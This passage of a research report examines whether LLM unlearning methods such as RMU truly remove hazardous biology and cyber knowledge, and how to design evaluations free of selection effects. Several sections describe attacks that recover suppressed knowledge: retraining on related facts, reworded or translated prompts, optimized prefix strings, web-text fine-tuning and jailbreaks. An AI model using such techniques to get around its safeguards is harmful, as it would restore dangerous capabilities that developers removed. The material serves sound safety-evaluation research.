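The original Zephyr model generally did slightly better after this change, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. With RMU, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points on MMLU overall, to nearly chance, and by almost 30 points on college biology. A version of RMU with extra training for robustness scored below chance in every reported category.

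RMU's design is a likely explanation. The method trains the model to produce disrupted activations when it reads text like the forget text, and a single term may be enough to trigger them. The model reads all the options before it chooses a letter, so a disruption at one option can affect its choice.

The 28-point loss is probably close to a worst case, because Thaker and colleagues used one term that is especially common in the forget text. When Hu and colleagues instead drew replacements from a long list of terms extracted from that text, RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a loss of 11 points. For three other unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB), accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the forget terms less likely, which makes them easier to reject as answers.

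Neither change shows that RMU's developers tuned on the test questions. The altered questions are of a different kind from the originals, so the losses reflect distribution shift. But the losses also show a serious side effect that the original retain score doesn't reflect. A model that scored 57% on MMLU could give a student a much worse answer to an ordinary biology question if the student mentions the virus behind COVID-19.

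### Newer benchmarks

Some later benchmarks make it harder for an unlearning method to succeed by sorting questions into two groups. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, DUSK, in which the documents overlap. The model must forget information that appears only in the forget documents and keep what those documents share with others. A filter that blocks everything related to a forget document would fail this test.

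Joining two questions, as BLUR does, is also a rather artificial test, because a program could split them apart. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) introduces more natural requests that ask about a forget author and a retain author in one question. Each request has separate reference answers for the two authors, so researchers can see whether a model leaked the fact about the forget author, lost the fact about the retain author, or both.

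*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) directly addresses training on test questions. Models seemed to forget and retain well under an earlier evaluation, which measured retention on the training questions. Testing on a new set called SUITE showed that some of these models had not forgotten the topic at all and had also lost knowledge they should have kept.

SUITE keeps several retain topics out of training. It also includes harmless questions that share only their wording with the forget questions. When the forget topic is the Challenger disaster, for example, one such question is how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. A method that had only learned to block questions of the form "how many seconds after" would get this wrong.

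These are better tests, but researchers don't have to use them. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that clearly separated forget and retain sets give overly optimistic results, yet *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, still pairs WMDP with MMLU. Developers can also tune on public questions. BLUR's questions are online, so a developer could now train a classifier to recognize joined questions and pass that test too. The 122 biology questions that Li, Pan and colleagues kept private don't have this weakness, but other researchers can't use them to check their own methods.

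## Is unlearned knowledge still there under tests the developers did not tune on?

For the most widely used unlearning methods, most of the knowledge is still there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. The models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of a model given the same retraining but no unlearning. A few newer methods do much better on this test, but their developers have started to tune on it.

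### Suppression and removal

Unlearning can remove an answer from a model's weights, or it can suppress the answer, leaving it in the weights but stopping the model from giving it when asked. Both produce the same low benchmark score, and Jang and Lee (2026) argue in *Suppression or Deletion* that no measure based only on a model's output can distinguish them. A low score on the forget set can therefore be accurate and free of selection effects but still be a flawed measure of what the model knows.

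Deeb and Roger define removal with an example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the model had learned that year in training. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the weights afterwards give no clue as to which year was correct. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

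### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger estimate this quantity with an experiment because nobody can compute it for a real language model. They divide the facts into five groups that share as little information as possible and apply unlearning to all five. They then retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth.

The test depends on the groups being independent. The year Pac-Man came out gives no hint of the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so retraining on one fact can't teach the other. But retraining can undo a general tendency not to answer, which the model acquired for all five groups at once. If retraining on four groups restores accuracy on the fifth, the answers must already have been in the weights. Older tests retrained the model on the same facts used to test it, which makes hidden knowledge hard to distinguish from new learning.

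Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- Years: events of the 20th century and their dates.
- Random Birthdays: invented people with random birth years, which the model first had to learn.
- MMLU: broad subject categories, so that whole subjects fall into different groups.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, left after aggressive filtering for overlap.

Deeb and Roger checked directly whether the birthdays were independent of one another. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% after retraining, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. That small excess may be luck, because they tried six learning rates, scored the model after each of six passes over the data, and kept the best score on the test group. If those 36 scores were independent, keeping the best one would raise a guessing model's score by about 5 or 6 points.

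The same choice slightly inflates the accuracy recovered by unlearned models. It should mostly cancel in their main measure, because the original model also goes through retraining:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after retraining)

They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, at strengths that lowered its accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. Before retraining, RMU, which scrambles activations on forget text, and gradient difference, which trains against the forget set and for the retain set, both substantially lowered accuracy on the forget set. Training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining, every recovery rate was above 88%. On the Years dataset, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to push retain accuracy down to 25%.

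The recovery rate makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is, because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 60%, a model that has lost all the knowledge and guesses would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% therefore means that about 79% of the accuracy above guessing has returned.

Deeb and Roger also built a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, with other birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set fell from about 98% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 92%. The test can therefore detect knowledge that is hidden person by person, and a high recovery rate is good evidence of suppression. A low rate doesn't prove removal, because the test could miss a method that hides each fact in a different part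 of the model.

### Changing the questions

Retraining requires access to the weights. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) mostly changed the prompt instead. Doshi and Stickland put five answered questions on an unrelated subject before the real one, added filler text, turned the question into a poem, replaced technical terms with common words, and translated it into other languages. They tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU trains the model against the forget text while keeping its behaviour on other text close to the original model's.

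The table gives accuracy in percent. The fourth column is the best result from any changed prompt, and the last is the result after the unlearned model was trained further on general web text.

| Questions, model and method | Original | Unlearned | Best changed prompt | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biology, Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6 | 7.4 | 25.9 | 64.7 |
| General biology, Zephyr, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 59.9 |
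| General biology, Llama 3, LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 39.6 | 71.3 |
| General biology, Llama 3, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 37.6 | 69.5 |
| WMDP biology, Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
| WMDP biology, Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| WMDP biology, Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
| WMDP biology, Llama 3, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |

Doshi and Stickland report that changing the prompts raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. That figure comes from Llama 3 with LLMU on the cybersecurity questions, where accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% that guessing would give. The unlearned scores are so low partly because Doshi and Stickland generally tried settings until accuracy on the benchmark fell below 20%, and a model can only score that far below chance by not answering. A rise from 3% to 25% could just mean that the model has started guessing again. Picking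 the best of many changed prompts also lets in some luck, this time in favour of the attack. The three results between 37% and 40% are too high for either explanation, so some knowledge did come back in those cases.

LLMU and RMU seem to fail differently. Llama 3 with LLMU answered only about 5% of the WMDP biology questions, but 59% of those answers were correct, though these may have been the easy questions. Llama 3 with RMU answered more often, but only 30% of its answers were correct.

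The recovery after training on web text is much stronger evidence that the knowledge was suppressed. Seven of the eight scores returned to within a point of their original values or exceeded them. General web text is unlikely to teach a model the answers to so many specialist questions, but unlike Deeb and Roger's test with birthdays, this one had no control model without the knowledge.

### Could the tests be teaching the answers?

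Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some of these tests put information into the model. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly. The model couldn't have known anything about those authors, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A retraining test on such questions would count those patterns as recovered knowledge.

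This is a fair objection to retraining tests on TOFU, and it may apply in part to three of Deeb and Roger's datasets, for which they had no control model that lacked the knowledge. But it can't explain their result for birthdays, where the control model stayed near chance and the recovery rate was still above 88%.

Feng, Xu and colleagues also found that recovery depends on the answer format. After retraining, unlearned models regained their original accuracy on WMDP biology when scored by the probability of each answer letter, but not when scored by the probability of the answer's text, especially if the unlearning method was NPO. Similarly, putting an automatically optimized string before the question raised accuracy to 53.9% for letters but only 26.3% for written answers.

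They suggest that the string might contain the answers, since 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits and the correct answers would need about 1,430. But the work they criticize used fewer than ten questions to optimize the string, so it is hard to see how it could contain answers to the other 1,300 or so. The difference between formats is the more serious point, because a model that can pick the right letter may be of little help to someone who needs an explanation.

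### Which measure of forgetting is reliable?

Retraining every candidate model takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly use measures that need less. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these measures on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model in *OpenUnlearning*.

The faithfulness test uses 30 models trained on data that included the forget-set facts and 30 trained on data that didn't. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher knowledge score to a random model from the first group than to a random model from the second, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

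To measure robustness, they took models that looked unlearned and retrained them on the forget set. A model that has really lost the facts should learn them no faster than one that never had them:

relearning robustness = (rise in score of a model never taught the facts) / (rise in score of the unlearned model), with a maximum of 1

They also compressed the weights to four bits per number. This adds no information, so a reliable knowledge score shouldn't rise.

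| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Extraction strength performed best overall. It measures how little of the correct answer a model needs before it completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio, on which TOFU's official score relies, was the best at distinguishing trained from untrained models but did badly on relearning. Many models that seemed by this measure to have forgotten the facts regained them faster than a model that had never seen them.

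Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods, trying 27 configurations of each to avoid comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. For each method, they picked the configuration with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, where utility covers general performance and fluent text. The final ranking added a privacy score, which is high when the model resembles one retrained without the forget set. They left privacy out of the tuning because real developers don't have such a retrained model.

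| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Rank with privacy | Rank without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3 | 7 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 4 (tied) | 2 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 4 (tied) | 4 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 4 (tied) | 8 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 7 | 3 |
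| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 |

Gradient difference moves from last to first when privacy is dropped from the ranking, although the models are the same. It forgets so much that it no longer resembles a model that never learned the facts. That ideal model has a forgetting score of only 0.31 and a utility of 0.99, which would place it behind six of the eight methods in the ranking without privacy, so that ranking seems a poor guide. The tuning used the same score as that ranking, so it favoured settings that forget too much, which may be partly why gradient difference came last once privacy counted.

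The choice of stress test can also change how unlearning methods rank. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that some methods hold up better than others against retraining on the forgotten topic but worse against training on unrelated data.

Dorna and colleagues consider tuning on the forget set acceptable because TOFU's goal is to erase exactly those facts. That reasoning is reasonable for a request to delete a fixed list of records, but it doesn't apply to WMDP, whose questions are only a sample of the hazardous knowledge developers want to remove.

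### Newer methods on the retraining test

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B with old and new methods. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining. Accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the correct option.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
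| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 | 46.1 → 64.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The older methods fail here, as they did in 2024, but the combination in the last row stays within about 7 points of guessing on all three datasets. It also barely lowers the model's MMLU score, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%.

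Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by where unlearning changes the activations. Most of the variation in activations lies along a few directions that many texts share, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. Retraining on some facts then reverses the change for all of them. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses is roughly

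1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. Changes along high-variance directions disappear quickly, and changes along the others last much longer. CIR, from Sondej and Yang's *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), filters the shared directions out of the weight updates. MCU, the new method, removes the K strongest directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Removing the same number of random directions instead gave 37.6% on cybersecurity after retraining, no better than CIR alone.

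The retraining test was new to RMU's developers, but Xiao and colleagues chose K by looking at accuracy after retraining. This probably improved their results only slightly, since the five values of K they report all gave between 31.3% and 33.3% on cybersecurity, and they didn't use the best one on biology. The small number of test questions is a bigger concern. A fifth of the questions is about 41 for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, so MCU's advantage over CIR alone could be partly luck. Another addition to CIR, which trains for robustness to small weight changes, did better than MCU on cybersecurity (28.5%) but worse on the other two datasets. Luck is much less likely to explain the 23-point difference from RMU.

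They also tried another attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. An attacker would need the original model to do this, and so would have no reason to, but the attack is a useful check because it wasn't used to choose K. They did not test jailbreaks or compression. Their theory explains why retraining is slow to reverse the changes, but it doesn't show that the information is gone.

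Other researchers avoid the problem by training a new model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a randomly initialized model to imitate the unlearned one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dangerous documents out of the training data from the start. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression of the dangerous topic during initial training, and reports more than double the resistance to later training on that topic, compared with either filtering alone or RMU. This resistance matters for safety, but it measures how hard it is to teach a model the topic, not whether the model still has hidden knowledge of it.

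### If the aim is only to stop ordinary users

Developers can reply that they meant only to keep ordinary users from getting the knowledge, not to remove it. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removal. If a company keeps the weights private and users can only type prompts, retraining results are weak evidence about the risk. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly distinguishes suppression, which under standard conditions protects against people without access to the weights, from true forgetting, which alone protects against everyone.

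The reply doesn't work for models with public weights, which anyone can retrain. It is also weak for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model, because the web-text result suggests a customer could undo the unlearning by accident.

Where the reply does apply, the right evidence comes from prompts the developers didn't tune on. Doshi and Stickland's changed prompts are a start, and RMU did fairly well on them for WMDP biology, scoring at most 29.3%. But these are still multiple-choice questions, which few people ask a chatbot. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) uses several task formats to test whether models have forgotten 200 well-known people, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) adds role-play and other adversarial prompts.

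Automated prompts may also miss what a persistent person would find. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which hand-written jailbreaks worked on RMU even though it had resisted many automated attacks. A convincing case for the weaker claim would therefore report how often people outside the development team can get written answers from the model. It would also report the same result for a model trained simply to refuse, since unlearning that only suppresses answers is worth using only if it works better than refusal training.

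## Which experimental design separates a real gain from a selected one?

The most reliable design is to lock one configuration and test it once on new questions from the same source. If the gain shrinks, selection is the likely cause, because neither the kind of question nor the measure has changed. Distinguishing distribution shift from a flawed measure requires further tests that each change one thing.

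| Design | What it detects |
|---|---|
| New questions from the same source, written after the configuration is locked | Selection, including design ideas that came from reading the old questions |
| Three-way split, with the configuration locked before the test | Selection of the configuration |
| Nested cross-validation | Selection by the tuning procedure, on average |
| A different dataset with the same measure | Distribution shift |
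| The same outputs scored another way | A flawed measure |

The three designs for detecting selection are in order of strength.

### Locking the configuration

Locking means writing down everything that could affect the score before running the test, then accepting the result even if it is disappointing. For steering, the written plan includes the layer, the strength, the training prompts, the way the model generates text, the grader and the main measure.

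Questions written after tuning can also catch a method designed around the old questions, which a three-way split misses. But the new questions may be harder than the old ones, as the new ImageNet images were. Researchers can check this by running a random sample of configurations on both sets. Nobody picked these configurations for their scores, so their average gain should stay about the same. If it falls too, the new questions are probably of a different kind.

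Holding out questions also leaves fewer for choosing. In one experiment, Hu and Tang used 8 questions to pick prompt rewrites and kept a rewrite only if it also did better on another 8. The final instructions scored 1.6 points lower on held-out questions than when they used all 16 for picking, though the difference could be chance.

### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

Nested cross-validation lets every question serve for both tuning and testing, but never in the same round. With 200 questions, it works like this:

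1. Divide the questions into five groups of 40, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Run the whole search on the other 160 questions. If the vector is built from these questions too, divide them again, so that each configuration is scored only on questions that didn't go into its vector.
4. Rebuild the vector with the winning configuration on all 160 questions, and score it on the 40 set aside.
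5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four groups, and average the five scores.

Each of the five rounds may produce a different configuration, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one configuration. Researchers run the same search once more on all 200 questions to get an intervention to use. The usual standard error is only approximate because the rounds share most of their tuning questions.

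With 200 configurations, the full procedure needs about 160,000 scored answers, four times as many as a single search. If the vectors come from separate data, it needs no more scored answers than a single search, because researchers can score every configuration on every question once and compute each round from the saved scores.

A common mistake is to tune once on all the questions and cross-validate afterwards. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter, explains that the repeated splits can't measure the effect of selection done outside them. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared tuning once with tuning afresh in every round, using a standard classifier that has only two settings. Tuning once gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points.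 On the thyroid data, the rate was 3.7% with tuning once and 4.3% with tuning in every round. Cawley and Talbot note that many of these differences are as large as the typical difference between competing methods.

*GGSS* (2026), a paper on steering image-and-text models to reduce bias, uses a simple version of this design. The researchers split their test prompts by the person shown, so that no one appeared in both halves, then chose the steering strength on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen strength matched the paper's main setting in six of eight cases, and measured bias fell in all eight, by 27% to 94%. The prompts showed only eight people, so the result is good evidence against a large selection effect but weak evidence about other faces.

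### Testing for distribution shift and a flawed measure

To test for distribution shift, researchers change only the questions and keep the locked configuration, answer format and grader. To test the measure, they rescore saved answers from the steered and unsteered models with a different grader or rule. The text is identical, so any change in the gain must come from the scoring. It is best to rescore answers from both the old and the new dataset, because a grader's errors can differ between them.

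### Random directions with the same search budget

Random vectors can produce part of a steering gain, even on fresh questions, so a steering method needs to be compared with control vectors. Raj compared CAA with three kinds at the locked layer and strength: random vectors of the same size, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated text as much as CAA does. CAA did much better than all three.

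Comparing the real vector with a random vector tried only once works on held-out questions. It would be unfair on the tuning questions, because the real vector's score there is the best of many attempts. An equal-budget control runs each random vector through the whole search and keeps its best score, so each random vector has the same chance of a lucky score as the real one.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), which concerns predictions from repeated measurements of the same people, shows how much a permutation test's false positive rate depends on repeating the model search. The researchers simulated data with no real signal and tested the best of several models against shuffled labels. With eight candidate models, refitting only the winner on the shuffled labels gave a false positive 24% of the time, compared with 4% when the whole search was repeated for each shuffle.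 With four candidates, the rates were 10% and 3%. The problem could well be worse for a steering search over 200 configurations.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls that test different things, and puts both through the same procedure as the real direction. Shuffled labels show what the fitting procedure produces when the labels carry no information. Random directions with the same statistical spread as ordinary activations show whether pushing in any typical direction would have the same effect.

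*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the control runs have the same shortlist sizes, search budget and thresholds as the real run. If c of B control searches do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

With 99 control searches, the lowest possible p-value is 1%. Running that many takes a lot of compute if the search is large, but 19 controls are enough to reach 5%.

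For model editing, the control could be a dummy edit that teaches the model an unrelated fact, tried over the same range of settings. For unlearning, the control could be unlearning harmless text, such as recipes. If that lowers the score on hazardous questions as much as the real method does, the real method is probably just damaging the model.

An equal-budget control can also produce a real gain. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) argues that the best of N random changes to a model's weights can yield a real improvement on a chosen task, by an amount that grows with √(log N), and that the same theory applies to steering directions. The control's best candidate therefore needs a test on fresh questions too. Any gain that remains there is real and didn't require the method's special direction, while the part that disappears was luck.

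### Equal tuning for prompting and finetuning

An experiment shouldn't compare a steering method that has 200 configurations with one hastily written prompt. Cawley and Talbot show what such unequal treatment can do. They compared three classifiers, tuning each one afresh on every split of the data, and found almost no difference, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then treated one classifier more favourably, using the median of its settings from five splits on every split. Its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, and its lead became statistically significant, even though the classifier itself was the same.

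*SteeringSafety* is a good example to follow when comparing steering methods, since it searches the same range of layers for each one. Equal tuning effort is harder to define between steering and prompting, because the same number of model calls can test many candidates on a few questions or a few candidates on many. When Hu and Tang gave the prompt optimizer GEPA 1,000 calls, it attempted about ten times as many prompt rewrites with 16 validation questions as with 256. The fairest approach is probably to give each method the same tuning questions and total compute, allow each to divide that compute differently between candidates and questions, and compare the results at several amounts of compute.

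### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team builds steering vectors for truthfulness from separate training data. It tries 20 layers at 10 strengths each, or 200 configurations, on 100 tuning questions. The best one raises the share of truthful answers from 50% to 70%. The team then locks that configuration and prepares 800 fresh questions from the same source.

Before the test, the team works out how small a gain it could detect. If steering changes the verdict on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the gain is about √(d/n). On the 100 tuning questions, 26 answers became truthful and 6 stopped being truthful, so d is 32%. With 800 test questions, the standard error is √(0.32/800), or 2.0 points. The team would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points, at the usual 5% significance level.

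Hundia and colleagues used 50 questions for multiple choice. With that many test questions, the standard error would be 8.0 points and the smallest detectable gain 22.4 points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of 20 points.

On the 800 fresh questions, 176 answers become truthful and 80 stop being truthful, a net gain of 12 percentage points. The team also runs the same search over layers and strengths for 20 random directions, and picks the one of 200 prompts that scores best on the same tuning questions.

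| Method | Gain on 100 tuning questions | Gain on 800 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 20 | 12 |
| Random directions, average | 11 | 1 |
| Prompting | 16 | 10 |

The steering gain is real, and steering in a random direction would produce almost none of it. But steering's lead over prompting has fallen from 4 points to 2, and a 2-point lead is probably too small for this test to detect.

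Next, the team runs the locked configuration on 800 questions from real users and scores all the saved answers with both the original grader and a stricter one that gives no credit for evasive answers.

| Questions | Gain with original grader | Gain with stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, same source | 12 | 9 |
| From real users | 7 | 3 |

Changing the questions costs 5 points with the original grader and 6 with the stricter one. Changing the grader costs 3 points on the fresh questions and 4 on the users' questions. The order of the steps therefore matters a little, and averaging the two orders gives a fair split:

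| Part of the reported gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 20 − 12 | 8.0 |
| Distribution shift | average of 12 − 7 and 9 − 3 | 5.5 |
| Flawed measure | average of 12 − 9 and 7 − 3 | 3.5 |
| Remainder | gain on users' questions, stricter grader | 3.0 |
| Total | | 20.0 |

These estimates are rough, even with 800 questions in each test. The 95% interval for selection is about 4 to 12 points. The interval for distribution shift is wider, about 0 to 11 points, because that estimate compares two separate sets of questions and includes the sampling error of both. The estimate for the measure is more precise because both graders score the same answers.

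The remaining gain of 3 points has an interval from about −1 to 7 if its standard error is also 2.0. The team would need about 2,800 questions to have the same 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points. It has shown that steering works on questions like those it tuned on, but not that steering helps real users.

### When no fresh questions exist

Researchers who have only the tuning scores can estimate how much the winner's lead should shrink. They need to know what share of the variation between configurations is real, and they can use the saved answers to estimate how much is noise. If v is the variance across questions of the difference between two configurations' scores, averaged over pairs of configurations, and n is the number of questions, the noise specific to each configuration has variance v/(2n).

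In the invented example, suppose that two configurations typically give different verdicts on 32% of the questions. The noise is then √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points. If the average configuration gained 2 points and the measured gains had a standard deviation of 6.5, the real share of the variation is

(6.5² − 4.0²) / 6.5² = 62%

The winning configuration's reported gain of 20 points was 18 above the average of 2, so its estimated true gain is 2 + 0.62 × 18, or 13.2 points. This estimate is much closer than the reported gain to the 12 points measured on fresh questions.

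Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on prompt rewrites. With 16 selection questions, the measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and the correction brought the average to within 0.6 points of the held-out result. It was much less reliable for a single setting. In 151 complete runs, it removed most of the average overstatement but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points for particular combinations of model and task. It also couldn't identify the inflation that builds up when a search reuses the same questions for many rounds.

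Corrections for multiple comparisons test only whether the gain could be zero. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of configurations. With 200 configurations, a gain must exceed about 3.7 standard errors to be significant, which is 20.7 points on the 100 tuning questions. The hypothetical gain of 20 points would narrowly miss this threshold, although 12 points of it are real.

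Bonferroni is this strict partly because it ignores the overlap between similar configurations. A better method compares the best real score with the best score from each control search. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this method to test which of many features differs most between two groups. The largest real difference was 31.55. Across 200 random shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached the real value. This rules out luck as the explanation, but no test of this kind corrects the estimated size of a gain.

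Researchers can also report every configuration instead of only the best one. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend this approach, called multiverse analysis, for social science. They re-ran one study of news coverage with 144 combinations of defensible choices. The estimate was positive every time, though some of the intervals included zero. The average over all the strengths in a steering grid has no selection effect, but it depends on how many of those strengths had no chance of working. Linde and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also have flexibility in choosing which combinations to include, and advise registering the important ones in advance.

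### The reusable holdout

Standard corrections assume that researchers listed all their configurations before seeing any scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that these corrections fail when each score influences what to try next, as it often does in tuning. Preregistering the whole analysis would avoid the problem, but Hardt (2015), a coauthor of the paper, calls preregistration too restrictive for most modern data analysis in a blog post.

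Their alternative, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues set out in *The reusable holdout*, is to let an algorithm called Thresholdout stand between the researcher and the held-out data. For each result the researcher wants to check, it does the following:

1. It computes the score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, it returns the training score.
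3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

The researcher learns very little about any single held-out example, so can't adapt a method to that example's quirks. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing anyone's personal data.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They picked the 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. It scored 63% on the reused held-out set. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. When 20 of the attributes did carry some information, they could still find a good classifier with Thresholdout.

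The number of failed checks that Thresholdout can handle grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples, so it suits large benchmarks with many users much better than a typical steering study. The threshold in the experiment was 4 points, but a score on 50 yes/no questions has a standard error of about 7. Most checks would exceed the threshold by chance, and the added noise would make the answers even less precise. With so few questions, locking the configuration is simpler and works better.

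### What if users tune on their own data?

A company that adopts a steering method will tune it on its own model and questions, so it may not matter whether the paper's locked configuration works elsewhere. This is a good reason for researchers to test the tuning procedure instead of one configuration, but it doesn't justify reporting the best tuning score.

Zhang and colleagues define the relevant quantity as

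θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))]

Here D is a set of tuning questions, B is the search budget, and â(B; D) is the configuration the search returns. W is a new question, and μ is the configuration's expected score on W, averaged over both possible tuning sets and new questions. A user who follows the same procedure should expect this score.

Nested cross-validation estimates something close to this for a user with about as many tuning questions as each round has. To cover users with more or fewer questions, researchers can repeatedly draw tuning sets of 50, 100 or 500 questions, run the whole search on each, and test every winner on questions outside its tuning set.

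The size of the tuning set can greatly affect the gain on held-out questions. Hu and Tang tested MIPROv2, a tool that writes a set of candidate prompts and searches among them. On question classification, the chosen prompts gained 11.4 points on held-out questions when the tool had 256 validation questions, and 5.8 points when it had 16. A user with 16 questions who relied on the 256-question result would expect about twice the gain measured with 16, even though that result is free of selection effects.

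The test must also use the same tuning procedure that users will. Cawley and Talbot found that taking the median of the settings from five tuning runs gave lower error rates than tuning once, even when no test example was used in tuning. The median setting is better, but only a user with five tuning sets could get it. Kelkar and colleagues similarly used the most common strength from five splits, so their result applies to users who repeat all five. Users who tune once should probably expect a slightly smaller gain.

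Even if a tuning procedure has been tested, a company that relies on one configuration as a safeguard still needs to check that configuration on held-out questions, because a procedure that works well on average can go badly in some runs. In Hu and Tang's experiments, comparing the starting and final prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred questions.

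## What should a paper on a safety intervention report?

A paper on a safety intervention should report where its questions came from, how many configurations the researchers tried, how they chose one, and how it scored on questions they hadn't used before. Readers can then judge how much of the gain could come from selection. Published proposals cover most of these points, but the checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, doesn't include the number of configurations tried.

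### What papers report now

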